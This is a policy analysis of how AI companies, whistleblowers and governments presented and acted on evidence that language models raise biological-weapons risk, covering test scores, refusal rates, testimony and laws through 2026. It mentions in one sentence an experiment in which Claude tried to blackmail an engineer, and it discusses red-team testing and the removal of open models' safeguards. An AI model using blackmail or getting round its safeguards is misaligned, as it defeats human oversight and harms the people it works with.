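Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to what people could already get than OpenAI had in earlier releases. They found that some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released on most of the biology tests. Even the worst-case version was only slightly ahead on most tests, though it had a clearer lead on a new test of troubleshooting. They concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public. They had not pushed the Chinese models to their limits in the same way, so the true gap was probably even smaller.

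OpenAI made Zuckerberg's argument with evidence. He had said that people could find the information on the internet, and OpenAI showed that they could get similar answers from DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 or Alibaba's Qwen 3. Its comparison was also better designed than anything either man presented at the forum.

The argument is weaker when developers use it repeatedly, because a developer that looks only at the difference from existing models might never find a reason to stop. If each new open model scores 4 points more on a biology test than the best one before it, every developer can fairly call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the public has a model that scores 40 points more. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold, prevents this.

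### How far open models trail

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates Chinese models for the American government. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

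| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Closest closed equivalent | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, worst-case version (August 2025) | Biology questions | o3 (April 2025) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested April 2026) | Overall ability | Leading American models of about August 2025 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

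The three lags are not strictly comparable. The first, the only one about biology, comes from a model that OpenAI built with the same expertise as its closed ones. The other two measure how far Chinese developers trailed American competitors. But all three are shorter than the nine months NTIA took to write its report.

The estimates allow a rough inference about biology. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the leading American models of about that month, and GLM-5.2 matched one released four months later. If biological knowledge kept pace with general ability, then in the first half of 2026 open-weight models probably reached roughly the level at which OpenAI had added safeguards. A developer can weaken a model in one field by filtering its training data, but halving some of gpt-oss's data had little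 effect.

There is less direct evidence. CAISI's main finding on biology was that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Officials can judge from this how easily a casual user could get an answer, but not how good the answer would be. The finding also matters less for an open model than for a closed one, because a determined user can remove an open model's safeguards. Anthropic ran its own biological tests on DeepSeek's models, but it had a commercial interest in the result.

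Government testers have published more about hacking. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it reported that the model trailed GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks but improved on earlier open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered the next generation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so the testers had at most eleven days to study the model before anyone could download it. That is enough time to run a thorough set of biology questions but not a laboratory trial with volunteers.

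An American restriction on open models would not have applied to any of these Chinese developers. Zuckerberg told senators in 2023 that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi and that it would be better for American companies to set the standard. He was right that other countries would compete. That competition is a reason to doubt that a purely national rule would work, but it does not make the models less capable of answering dangerous questions.

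## Statements by company insiders and Anthropic, 2024–2025

When Amodei testified in July 2023, outsiders could compare his account of the tests only with a post that Anthropic published the next day. By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing system cards, their own reports on a model's tests and risks, with their main models. These let outsiders compare a statement to Congress with a written summary of the results, but the questions, the model's answers and the marking mostly stay private.

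### William Saunders on OpenAI's o1

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on methods for controlling AI systems that may outsmart the people supervising them. He resigned in February 2024. On 17 September he testified under oath to the subcommittee that had heard Amodei. Five days earlier, OpenAI had announced o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers.

Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, called o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk" because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He cited no source, but his wording closely follows a summary in OpenAI's *o1 system card*, where the company wrote that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini could "help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". OpenAI therefore rated both models Medium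 for biological risk, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical.

Saunders kept the most important qualifications, saying that the help was for experts, with planning, and for a threat that already existed. He left out OpenAI's next two points, that the risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal, and that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. He partly made up for this when Blumenthal asked about the departure of a senior safety researcher. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said that OpenAI was not ready for "high risk" models, meaning those that could start to assist novices, and he spoke of them as still to come. Overall, his testimony gave roughly OpenAI's own view of o1.

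The word "first" also came from public information. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low for biological threats, and the day before the hearing, Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) reported that Medium was the highest level the company had ever given a model. The word is consistent with OpenAI's ratings but not with Alstott's testimony to Congress a year earlier that existing models could already assist with biological attacks.

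Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before the announcement, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he had seen the o1 tests. He said that for long periods while he worked there, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI often set a release date first and then fitted the safety work into the time left.

Outsiders could not check the first of these claims, but OpenAI's publication gives some support to the second. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, received o1-preview on 3 September and had until 9 September to study it, though it had worked with an earlier version since late August. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. It was testing how well they act on their own, so its findings do not directly concern biology, but the dates show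 how little time one outside tester had.

### The evidence behind the Medium rating

OpenAI had some evidence for its claim that o1 could help experts. Six biologists spent a week answering questions about biological threats with a version of o1-preview that lacked its final safety training. All six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, and two said it had given them information they would not have found online. They also complained that it invented citations and had trouble with very long protocols.

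In a separate exercise, 44 specialists compared the models' answers with answers that human experts had written with internet access. They judged o1-preview's answers more accurate than the experts' 72 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's about 52 per cent of the time, which is close to even. The specialists were judging written answers, so the results are evidence of the models' knowledge. The week-long exercise came closer to testing planning, but OpenAI reported only its six participants' opinions of the model. Such opinions may be a poor guide, since one of the teams most pleased with its chatbot in RAND's experiment wrote the worst plan.

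The claim that o1 could not help non-experts was weaker. OpenAI reasoned that making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skill, which the models could not replace. That is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge, and it may well be right, but OpenAI had not yet tested it. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company was still developing a hands-on laboratory test when it released o1-preview. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In the meantime, OpenAI relied on written questions as an early indicator.

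On those questions, the version of o1-preview without safety training scored about 75 per cent on finding faults in laboratory protocols, up from 57 per cent for GPT-4o, but it did no better than GPT-4o on planning a common type of genetic engineering. OpenAI wrote that the new models were "non-trivially outperforming" GPT-4o on questions about tacit knowledge, but its own chart shows them scoring 69 and 70 per cent against GPT-4o's 67. Readers in 2024 could check OpenAI's claim against its chart, but nobody could check Casagrande's "sometimes" and "nearly always" in the same way.

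The rating mattered because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated Medium but not one rated High, unless added safeguards brought the risk back down. The critique on LessWrong makes this point too. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to be confident that novices gained little, and it had tested this half of its judgement less. Saunders would have had a stronger case if he had told the senators this instead of repeating the half that OpenAI had already admitted.

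### What Saunders asked for

Saunders wanted the law to require third-party tests before and after release and said that the results "must be shared", but did not say with whom. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who testified beside him, expected the government's new AI Safety Institute to do much of its testing behind closed doors, which she thought reasonable. She told the senators that outsiders would find the work hard to judge, and that Congress should ask the institute how well it was going. Her proposal would help lawmakers more than scientists. If Saunders meant that the results should be published, he was asking for much more than she was.

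He also described a less formal check on companies, their employees' ability to contradict them. He said that when he resigned, OpenAI gave every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused to sign stood to lose their shares. An open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which he attached to his testimony, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they cover illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Whistleblower protection matters for private evidence because a developer's own staff would probably be the first to know if its summary of a biology test were misleading.

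Saunders finished by putting the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 per cent or more. Amodei had given the subcommittee no such estimate in 2023. Saunders was talking about advanced AI in general, and did not say how much of the 10 per cent came from biology.

### Anthropic's submission to the White House

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic's submission of 6 March (Anthropic, 2025) dealt mostly with chips, electricity and government purchasing, but its first recommendation was about testing for national security risks. The company wrote that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development". It said it had found this in its own tests and "validated" the findings in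 voluntary exercises with the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security.

A White House official could check the claim through two footnotes. One correctly cites the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other, attached to the claim about the institutes, cites Anthropic's June 2024 announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cannot document tests of a model released in February 2025. This was probably a clerical slip, but it left the most valuable part of the claim without a valid citation. Confirmation by a government would have answered the complaint that outsiders had only the company's word.

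Thirteen days later, Anthropic published a fuller and calmer account, *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). The company wrote that the institutes' testing had "contributed to our understanding" of what the model could do, and that it had drawn on their analysis when deciding which safeguards the model needed. The institutes could have contributed in this way without confirming Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic did not report what either institute had found, so outsiders cannot tell whether "validated" was fair.

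Anthropic found that in a year, Claude had gone from scoring below leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to comfortably beating them, but it was still worse than experts at interpreting scientific figures. Some of the biodefence specialists who questioned the model noticed that it knew more about certain aspects of weapons, while others thought its plans contained too many critical failures for an attack to succeed. From these results and its study with novices, Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a malicious novice through the key practical steps and remained below the level at which it would consider the risk to national security substantially higher.

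The submission's account of how models were improving is consistent with the post's account of how capable they had become, because a model can improve at a worrying rate and still be of little use to an attacker. But the passage in the submission left out how capable the models were. One more sentence, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still below Anthropic's own danger line, would have made it as balanced as the post. As in the Senate in 2023, the version written for policymakers was the more alarming one. eWeek's *Anthropic Warns White House* then made it a little more alarming by changing "concerning" to "disturbing".

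The virology test is the best evidence in either document. Because SecureBio, the non-profit that later helped to test gpt-oss, designed it, other developers and researchers could ask other models the same questions. Anthropic also showed the results for successive versions of Claude. A forecaster in 2023 would have needed this kind of series to judge Amodei's timing. Like any test of knowledge, however, the test could not measure uplift.

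Anthropic's requests had also become more cautious. In 2023 Amodei had asked Congress for compulsory tests of new and more powerful models. Now the company wrote that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and give testers access to classified computers. Its forecast was also broader. It expected "dramatic" advances over the next two to four years, especially in areas relevant to biological weapons and hacking, but gave no date for a substantial risk of attack.

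On the day of the submission, Axios (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founders Amodei and Jack Clark would meet officials and congressional Republicans the following week, mainly to discuss export controls and China. The submission had already connected China with biology through DeepSeek's R1.

### Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In the March submission, Anthropic wrote that R1 had answered most of its questions about turning biological agents into weapons, even when the requests were plainly malicious. Anthropic conceded in the same paragraph that R1 had no "direct national security-relevant capabilities".

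Clark, who is also Anthropic's head of policy, gave Congress the scores in June, when he testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party at a hearing about why the United States had to lead in AI. The opening statements in the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), focus on censorship, smuggled chips and Americans' data flowing to China. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified with Clark, said superintelligent AI in the wrong hands might develop "incurable super viruses", and asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure such dangers. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, an admiring commentary on LessWrong, highlighted a question about an experiment in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer.

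In an addendum to *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) reported the results of a set of tests on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, and how many times models had refused to answer 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. Anthropic had tested both the original R1 and an update, R1-0528, which DeepSeek released in late May.

| Model | Released | Score on pathogen tests, out of 100 | Refusals, out of 24 |
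|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | About 17 | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | About 50 | Not given |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | About 22 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Over 80 | 12 or 13 |

(Clark gave refusal counts of 13 and 12 for two "Claude 4 models" without saying which was which.)

Clark gave more numbers than Amodei had given the Senate, but he did not explain the scale. He did not say what a score of 100 would mean, how human experts scored or at what point a model would become useful to an attacker. Anthropic's other statements provide a rough comparison. The company described a model that scored about 17 as having no direct relevance to national security, and one that scored about 50 as showing concerning improvements but still below its danger line. People outside the company could not tell what a score over 80 implied.

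Clark did not stress that, by the tests in the table, the model that knew most about pandemic pathogens was American and made by Anthropic. Anthropic's score rose by at least 30 points in the three months between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, while DeepSeek's rose by about 5 points in four months. Clark argued that Anthropic manages such risks through testing and controls and that DeepSeek does not. The refusals partly support him, since a gap between 4 and 12 out of 24 is unlikely to be luck, but the more capable model still answered about half of the questions. Clark wrote that R1-0528 had fallen well below "the expected 50% refusal threshold" for such content. He did not say who had set that threshold, which Anthropic's own models only just reached.

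On the hardest questions in one test of biological weaponization, however, R1 beat the newest Claude models, and both R1 and Claude beat human experts. Clark called this "an interesting exception" and offered no explanation. The question set may have been small enough for chance to affect the result, or Claude may have lost marks by refusing to answer. Later in the addendum, he wrote that if a model outscored the leading American models on Anthropic's evaluations, the company would think its abilities worthy of national security consideration. R1 had done so on these questions. Clark presumably meant a model that was ahead across the tests as a whole, though he did not say so.

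### Clark's written answers

After the hearing, members sent Clark further questions, which he answered in September. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked how urgent the threat from models like R1 was. According to her summary of his testimony, R1 answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, whereas American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests", although by Clark's own figures the American models refused only about half.

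Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, repeated those figures without correcting her. His main finding was that DeepSeek's R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks", though he added that they often complied with harmful requests. In another answer, he wrote that such "uninhibited" models could help people pursue harmful aims that a properly safeguarded model would refuse to assist.

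Both points could be true if R1 gave attackers some convenience but little they could not get elsewhere. Clark reported no comparison with an internet search, so his answers do not show whether R1 provided any uplift. His September answers also contained less evidence than he had given in June. They replaced the pathogen scores with the remark that the updated model had made "limited progress" in biodefence tests. They also left out the exception on which R1 beat Claude, and so mentioned no result that favoured DeepSeek.

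Clark wanted to keep the tests private because developers who saw the questions could train their models to do well on them, which would make the scores meaningless. This differs from the usual worry about information hazards. He pointed out that R1-0528 had looked close to the best American models on some public tests but not on Anthropic's private ones. His reason for secrecy is sound, but outsiders cannot see the private results, so preferring them to the public ones means trusting a competitor that was also asking Congress for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

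Outsiders could still check part of Clark's account, because anyone can download R1. Researchers could ask it suitable questions of their own, count the refusals, and get a fair idea of whether 4 in 24 was typical. Checking the pathogen scores would be much harder, since it would require comparable tests and specialists to mark the answers.

Stevens also asked how Congress could keep government tests confidential and hard to game. Clark replied that Anthropic's national security expertise was limited compared with the government's, and that officials needed to develop tests that people would accept as legitimate. He wanted Congress to strengthen CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and have it evaluate models under confidential protocols before they spread widely. This would have given lawmakers a tester with no product to sell, though the public would still have had only a summary.

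## How governments and critics responded

In September 2025, Clark asked Congress to have a government body test AI models in confidence. By then, the federal government had made and cancelled a rule requiring developers to hand over their private results. Two of the five main federal measures of 2023 and 2024 came before Amodei testified in July 2023, and only one was based on named warnings about biology, so officials' actions cannot all be treated as responses to him.

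| Measure | Date | Link to the warnings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Budd biosecurity bill | 18 July 2023 | Mentions warnings but names none | No recorded action after introduction |
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | Four days before Amodei testified | Eight more companies joined in September |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Follows his hearing but omits biological weapons | Congress did not enact it |
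| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Addresses the same danger but cites no testimony on it | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Romney framework | 16 April 2024 | Cites Alstott, Casagrande, RAND and Esvelt's group | Became a bill that expired with that Congress |

### The measures that came first

Senators Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced their bill a week before Amodei's hearing. In their press release, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Office of Senator Markey, 2023), they referred to "increasing warnings" that AI might let people with little technical knowledge design chemical or biological weapons.

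The U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) would have directed the health official in charge of emergency preparedness to assess whether AI, including open-source and large language models, could help someone develop new pathogens or weapons, deliberately or by accident. The bill would not have restricted any model. It also gave the official no power to demand companies' test results, so the assessment would have depended on published evidence and whatever developers chose to share.

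The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which both work on preventing biological catastrophes, endorsed the bill. Titus, who warned the December forum against overreacting, also saw it as a good opportunity for the broader risk assessments he wanted. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), lists no action on the bill after its introduction. Disagreement over the evidence probably didn't stop the bill, since its purpose was to collect evidence.

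Three days after the announcement, seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm summary, quotes the first, which covers internal and external red teaming for national security concerns "such as bio, cyber". Independent experts were to do part of the testing. According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, the companies also promised to report flaws and risks publicly. This promise was unenforceable, and nobody had defined how much detail a report should contain. Anthropic's post five days later arguably kept the promise, although it gave conclusions without scores.

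The administration was also preparing an executive order by then, according to the White House fact sheet on the commitments, *Biden Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Amodei's public forecast therefore cannot have prompted either measure. His earlier private briefings or Casagrande's box of test tubes might have contributed, but no public document links them to the commitments or the order.

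### A licensing plan without biology

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework for an AI law six weeks after the hearing. The Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023) lists Amodei among the witnesses at the hearings that preceded it. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

The senators' plan would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to hold a licence from an independent body. To get one, they would have to test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. This is close to the compulsory testing Amodei had requested, but the senators did not mention biological weapons. Their national security section dealt with exports of models and hardware to countries such as China and Russia, and the harms they wanted to prohibit directly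 included sexual deepfakes and election interference. Blumenthal presented the plan at a hearing on 12 September. The harms he named there included privacy breaches, impersonation and invented answers, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He also repeated what he had told Sam Altman, that his own nightmare was mass unemployment.

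The subcommittee's plan did not visibly reflect the most specific warning it had heard, which was also the only one with a date. A licensing body could still have tested for biological risks under its general powers. The plan would also have helped with private evidence by giving independent researchers access to the data they needed to evaluate models. Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023.

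### What the executive order required

President Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, went further on biology than anything Congress had proposed, and it took effect without a vote. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department.

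Its definition of such models included any that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use biological weapons, even if the developer had added safeguards. Officials were therefore supposed to consider what a model could do without those safeguards, which was the condition in Amodei's written forecast.

The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red teaming. Until it did, each developer had to give the government the results of any tests it had run on whether its model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. For the first time, federal officials could demand the kind of evidence Amodei and Casagrande had only summarised. But a company that had done no such tests had nothing to hand over, and the order did not require anyone to publish the results.

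The interim rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Specialised biological tools take much less computing to train than chatbots, so the lower threshold could cover some of the design tools that Titus thought deserved separate treatment.

Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to assess AI's potential to help make biological and other weapons, and the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies. Federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders, a rule that addressed the weakness exposed by the box of test tubes.

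The order's biological provisions cite no testimony. Their language about lowering barriers for non-experts resembles Amodei's and Casagrande's, but biosecurity specialists had used similar language for years, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The order also left the baseline problem to the agencies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* how experts would evaluate biological risk with and without AI tools.

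### Esvelt's classroom exercise

Lawmakers could cite a published example from June 2023, the preprint *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* by Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and three colleagues. It described how students without scientific training, on a course at MIT, spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested candidate viruses, outlined how scientists make them from synthetic DNA, and advised on obtaining materials and outside help.

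Unlike Anthropic's tests, the exercise was public, and it used novices, the people most of the warnings were about. But Esvelt had no comparison group using only a search engine, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions. An hour's work by a few groups of students is also weak evidence of how often a chatbot would give a novice correct answers, and students on a course about such dangers probably knew better than most people what to ask.

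Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. They based this claim about laboratory work, and perhaps about attacks, on evidence about knowledge. Some of the group worked with SecureDNA, which develops screening for DNA orders, and they recommended universal screening. The recommendation may still be right, but lawmakers could not avoid interested parties by turning from companies to academics.

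### The letter that cited its sources

Mitt Romney heard Alstott testify in September 2023. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*, he told the witnesses that they were closer to the details than the technology "luminaries" who had been briefing senators. Seven months later, he and three colleagues, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, sent Schumer's working group a letter proposing federal rules for extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks (U.S. Senate, 2024). They cited Alstott's testimony, Casagrande's statement, RAND's experiment, Esvelt's exercise and several government assessments, but not Amodei.

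The senators wrote that certain models "could produce outputs that could assist" in developing or using a biological weapon, a much more cautious claim than Alstott's testimony. They conceded the sceptics' main point, that a dedicated person could find much of the information online, but replied that the danger came from collecting it in one tool that non-experts could use. That is a reasonable hypothesis about uplift, and RAND had already tested a version of it.

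The senators' footnote on RAND cites the interim report of October 2023, which staff had last consulted on 18 December. Nearly three months before the letter, RAND published the final results, which showed no significant benefit from chatbots. Staff were still checking other references in February. They probably overlooked the update, but the senators cited the study in support of their concern without mentioning its main finding.

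The four sources were also less independent than they looked. Alstott oversaw RAND's experiment, Casagrande's firm took part in it, and Casagrande had probably carried Esvelt's test tubes to the White House. If four independent observers each double the odds that a claim is true, together they multiply those odds by sixteen. The combined increase is much smaller when the observers have relied on each other's work.

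Under the framework, developers would notify an oversight body before training a very large model and obtain a licence before releasing it. The body would consider only the four risks. It might license a low-risk model for open release and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if they were built for bioengineering. The senators left out the lower limit that Biden's order set for such models, so a dangerous but smaller design tool would not have been covered.

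Schumer's group published its own report the following month. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the report largely sidestepped AI's threat to human life, and Romney complained that the United States had still taken no regulatory action to restrict the most dangerous uses. In December, he and his colleagues turned the framework into a bill, joined by Hassan, who had chaired Alstott's hearing. The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* announced that the bill would create a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired when the Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate at the same time.

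### What survived the change of president

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when it was less than fifteen months old. He did so through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda in all. His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and none was specific to AI. Nothing in the document suggests that officials had reviewed the biological evidence and found it weak.

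Federal DNA screening policy partly survived under Trump. In May 2025 he ordered the government to revise or replace the screening framework that grew out of Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. ASPR, the federal preparedness office that Markey and Budd had wanted to study AI, posted a notice, *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, that agencies would do so.

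In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration acknowledged that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. It proposed that federally funded institutions use only DNA suppliers with strong screening, that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and that CAISI evaluate leading models for national security risks. Both the Biden and Trump administrations accepted that the danger was plausible, but the Trump administration dropped the requirement for companies to report their biological tests and relied on their cooperation instead. Two months after the plan, Clark asked Congress to strengthen roughly this kind of cooperation.

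### State law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, including mass-casualty biological attacks. Congress had passed no comparable law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Biden's executive order had addressed the same problem by setting a lower reporting threshold for biological models.

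Newsom then commissioned a report from academic experts, who wrote in June 2025 that the evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks had grown. They relied partly on the companies' own reports, so the warnings had a traceable effect on policy here. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release new models. These risks include expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

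The California law lets a company remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the company must explain why and keep the complete version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. In principle this covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, though a forecast like Amodei's would be hard to prove misleading. Outsiders still can't see the tests, but a company now risks a penalty if it misrepresents them in its summary.

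### Who gains from the rules

Critics said companies were issuing the warnings to frighten lawmakers into writing rules that would hold back their competitors. In the best-known version of this charge, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Clark about AI in general. Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a national standard, that it sold its models to many start-ups and had no reason to harm them, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, spared small companies.

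Amodei's last point is correct. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Romney's framework covered only the largest models, and the senators wrote that new requirements must not "bar new entrants". A fixed cost of $10 million would be trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $20 million, so exempting smaller companies removes much of the argument that disclosure rules protect large companies from competition.

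The argument is stronger against licensing. If a regulator had restricted a model to vetted customers, Meta would have had to abandon its approach to releasing Llama, while Anthropic, which does not publish its models' parameters, would have carried on much as before. Stricter controls on chip exports, which Anthropic wanted, would hurt its Chinese competitors.

Blumenthal and Hawley took conflicts of interest seriously enough to propose strict rules on them for the licensing body's staff. Yoshua Bengio had gone further at the July 2023 hearing. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), he said that the organisations defending humanity against rogue AI should not be for profit. He also asked for licences, and Stuart Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw models that broke the rules, for example by helping terrorists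 build biological weapons. Neither professor was selling a chatbot, yet both proposed controls at least as strict as Amodei's, so commercial interest is not needed to explain why someone would ask for them.

### Who paid for the advice

Critics also objected to the donors behind Washington's experts. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was financing fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Critics told Politico that the network drew lawmakers' attention away from existing harms to speculative catastrophes, and favoured rules that would suit the leading companies. In December Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had influenced Biden's order.

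If that is right, RAND's advice affected federal policy more directly than Amodei's testimony did. It would also help explain why the executive order combined reporting rules with DNA screening, since Alstott had recommended to the Senate six weeks earlier that gene-synthesis customers and orders be checked.

The funding is a good reason to ask whether lawmakers were hearing a wide enough range of opinion. Titus made a similar complaint, without mentioning donors, when he told the December forum that the discussion of doomsday scenarios came mostly from AI developers and biosecurity specialists. He wanted economists, doctors, drug developers and patients to take part too. But donors tend to fund people who already share their concerns, so their agreement doesn't show that the money changed anyone's opinion. RAND's record also counts against the claim that donors bought its opinions. A month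 after Politico's second article, it published the experiment that sceptics have cited ever since.

### What a motive can show

A speaker's stake in a warning affects how much a listener should learn from it. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. If a disinterested expert would warn of it 90 per cent of the time when it was real and 10 per cent when it was not, the expert's warning should raise the senator's estimate to about 69 per cent. If a company that profits from alarm would warn of it 95 per cent of the time when it was real and 60 per cent when it was not, the company's warning should raise the estimate only to about 28 per cent.

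Anthropic's motives make its warning much weaker evidence of danger, but the warning does not make the danger less likely than it was before the company spoke. It would be a mistake to conclude from those motives that the company's claims are false, or to accept the claims because Amodei seems sincere. His sincerity would rule out lying, but he could still have misjudged what the tests meant.

The same reasoning applies to those who offered reassurance. OpenAI had a commercial reason to rate its models below High, and Meta had one to present Llama as harmless. Sacks came to government from venture capital, which generally does better with fewer rules. If lawmakers had ignored everyone with a financial interest, they would have had few people left to hear from except academics and officials, who mostly lacked access to the unguarded models.

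Critics had a stronger case when they complained that outsiders could not check the companies' claims. Independent testing would solve this problem, because a result that others can repeat does not depend on the tester's motives. Publishing the test questions would be dangerous, but that is no reason to withhold them from a government tester with the right clearances. Biden's order could have given officials some of the material for such tests, but the Trump administration left them with what companies would share voluntarily.

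By 2026 at least one lawmaker had stopped taking such assurances on trust. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, wrote to Amodei on 2 September about hacking incidents involving Anthropic's models. Anthropic had said its ordinary safeguards would have prevented them, which Casar dismissed as "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs (Casar (2026)). No senator had been so blunt about the biology tests in July 2023. But logs of a hacking incident are easier to release than a model's answers about pathogens, so a lawmaker who made the same demand about biology would probably have to read the material in a closed room.

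## What the companies' own model tests later showed

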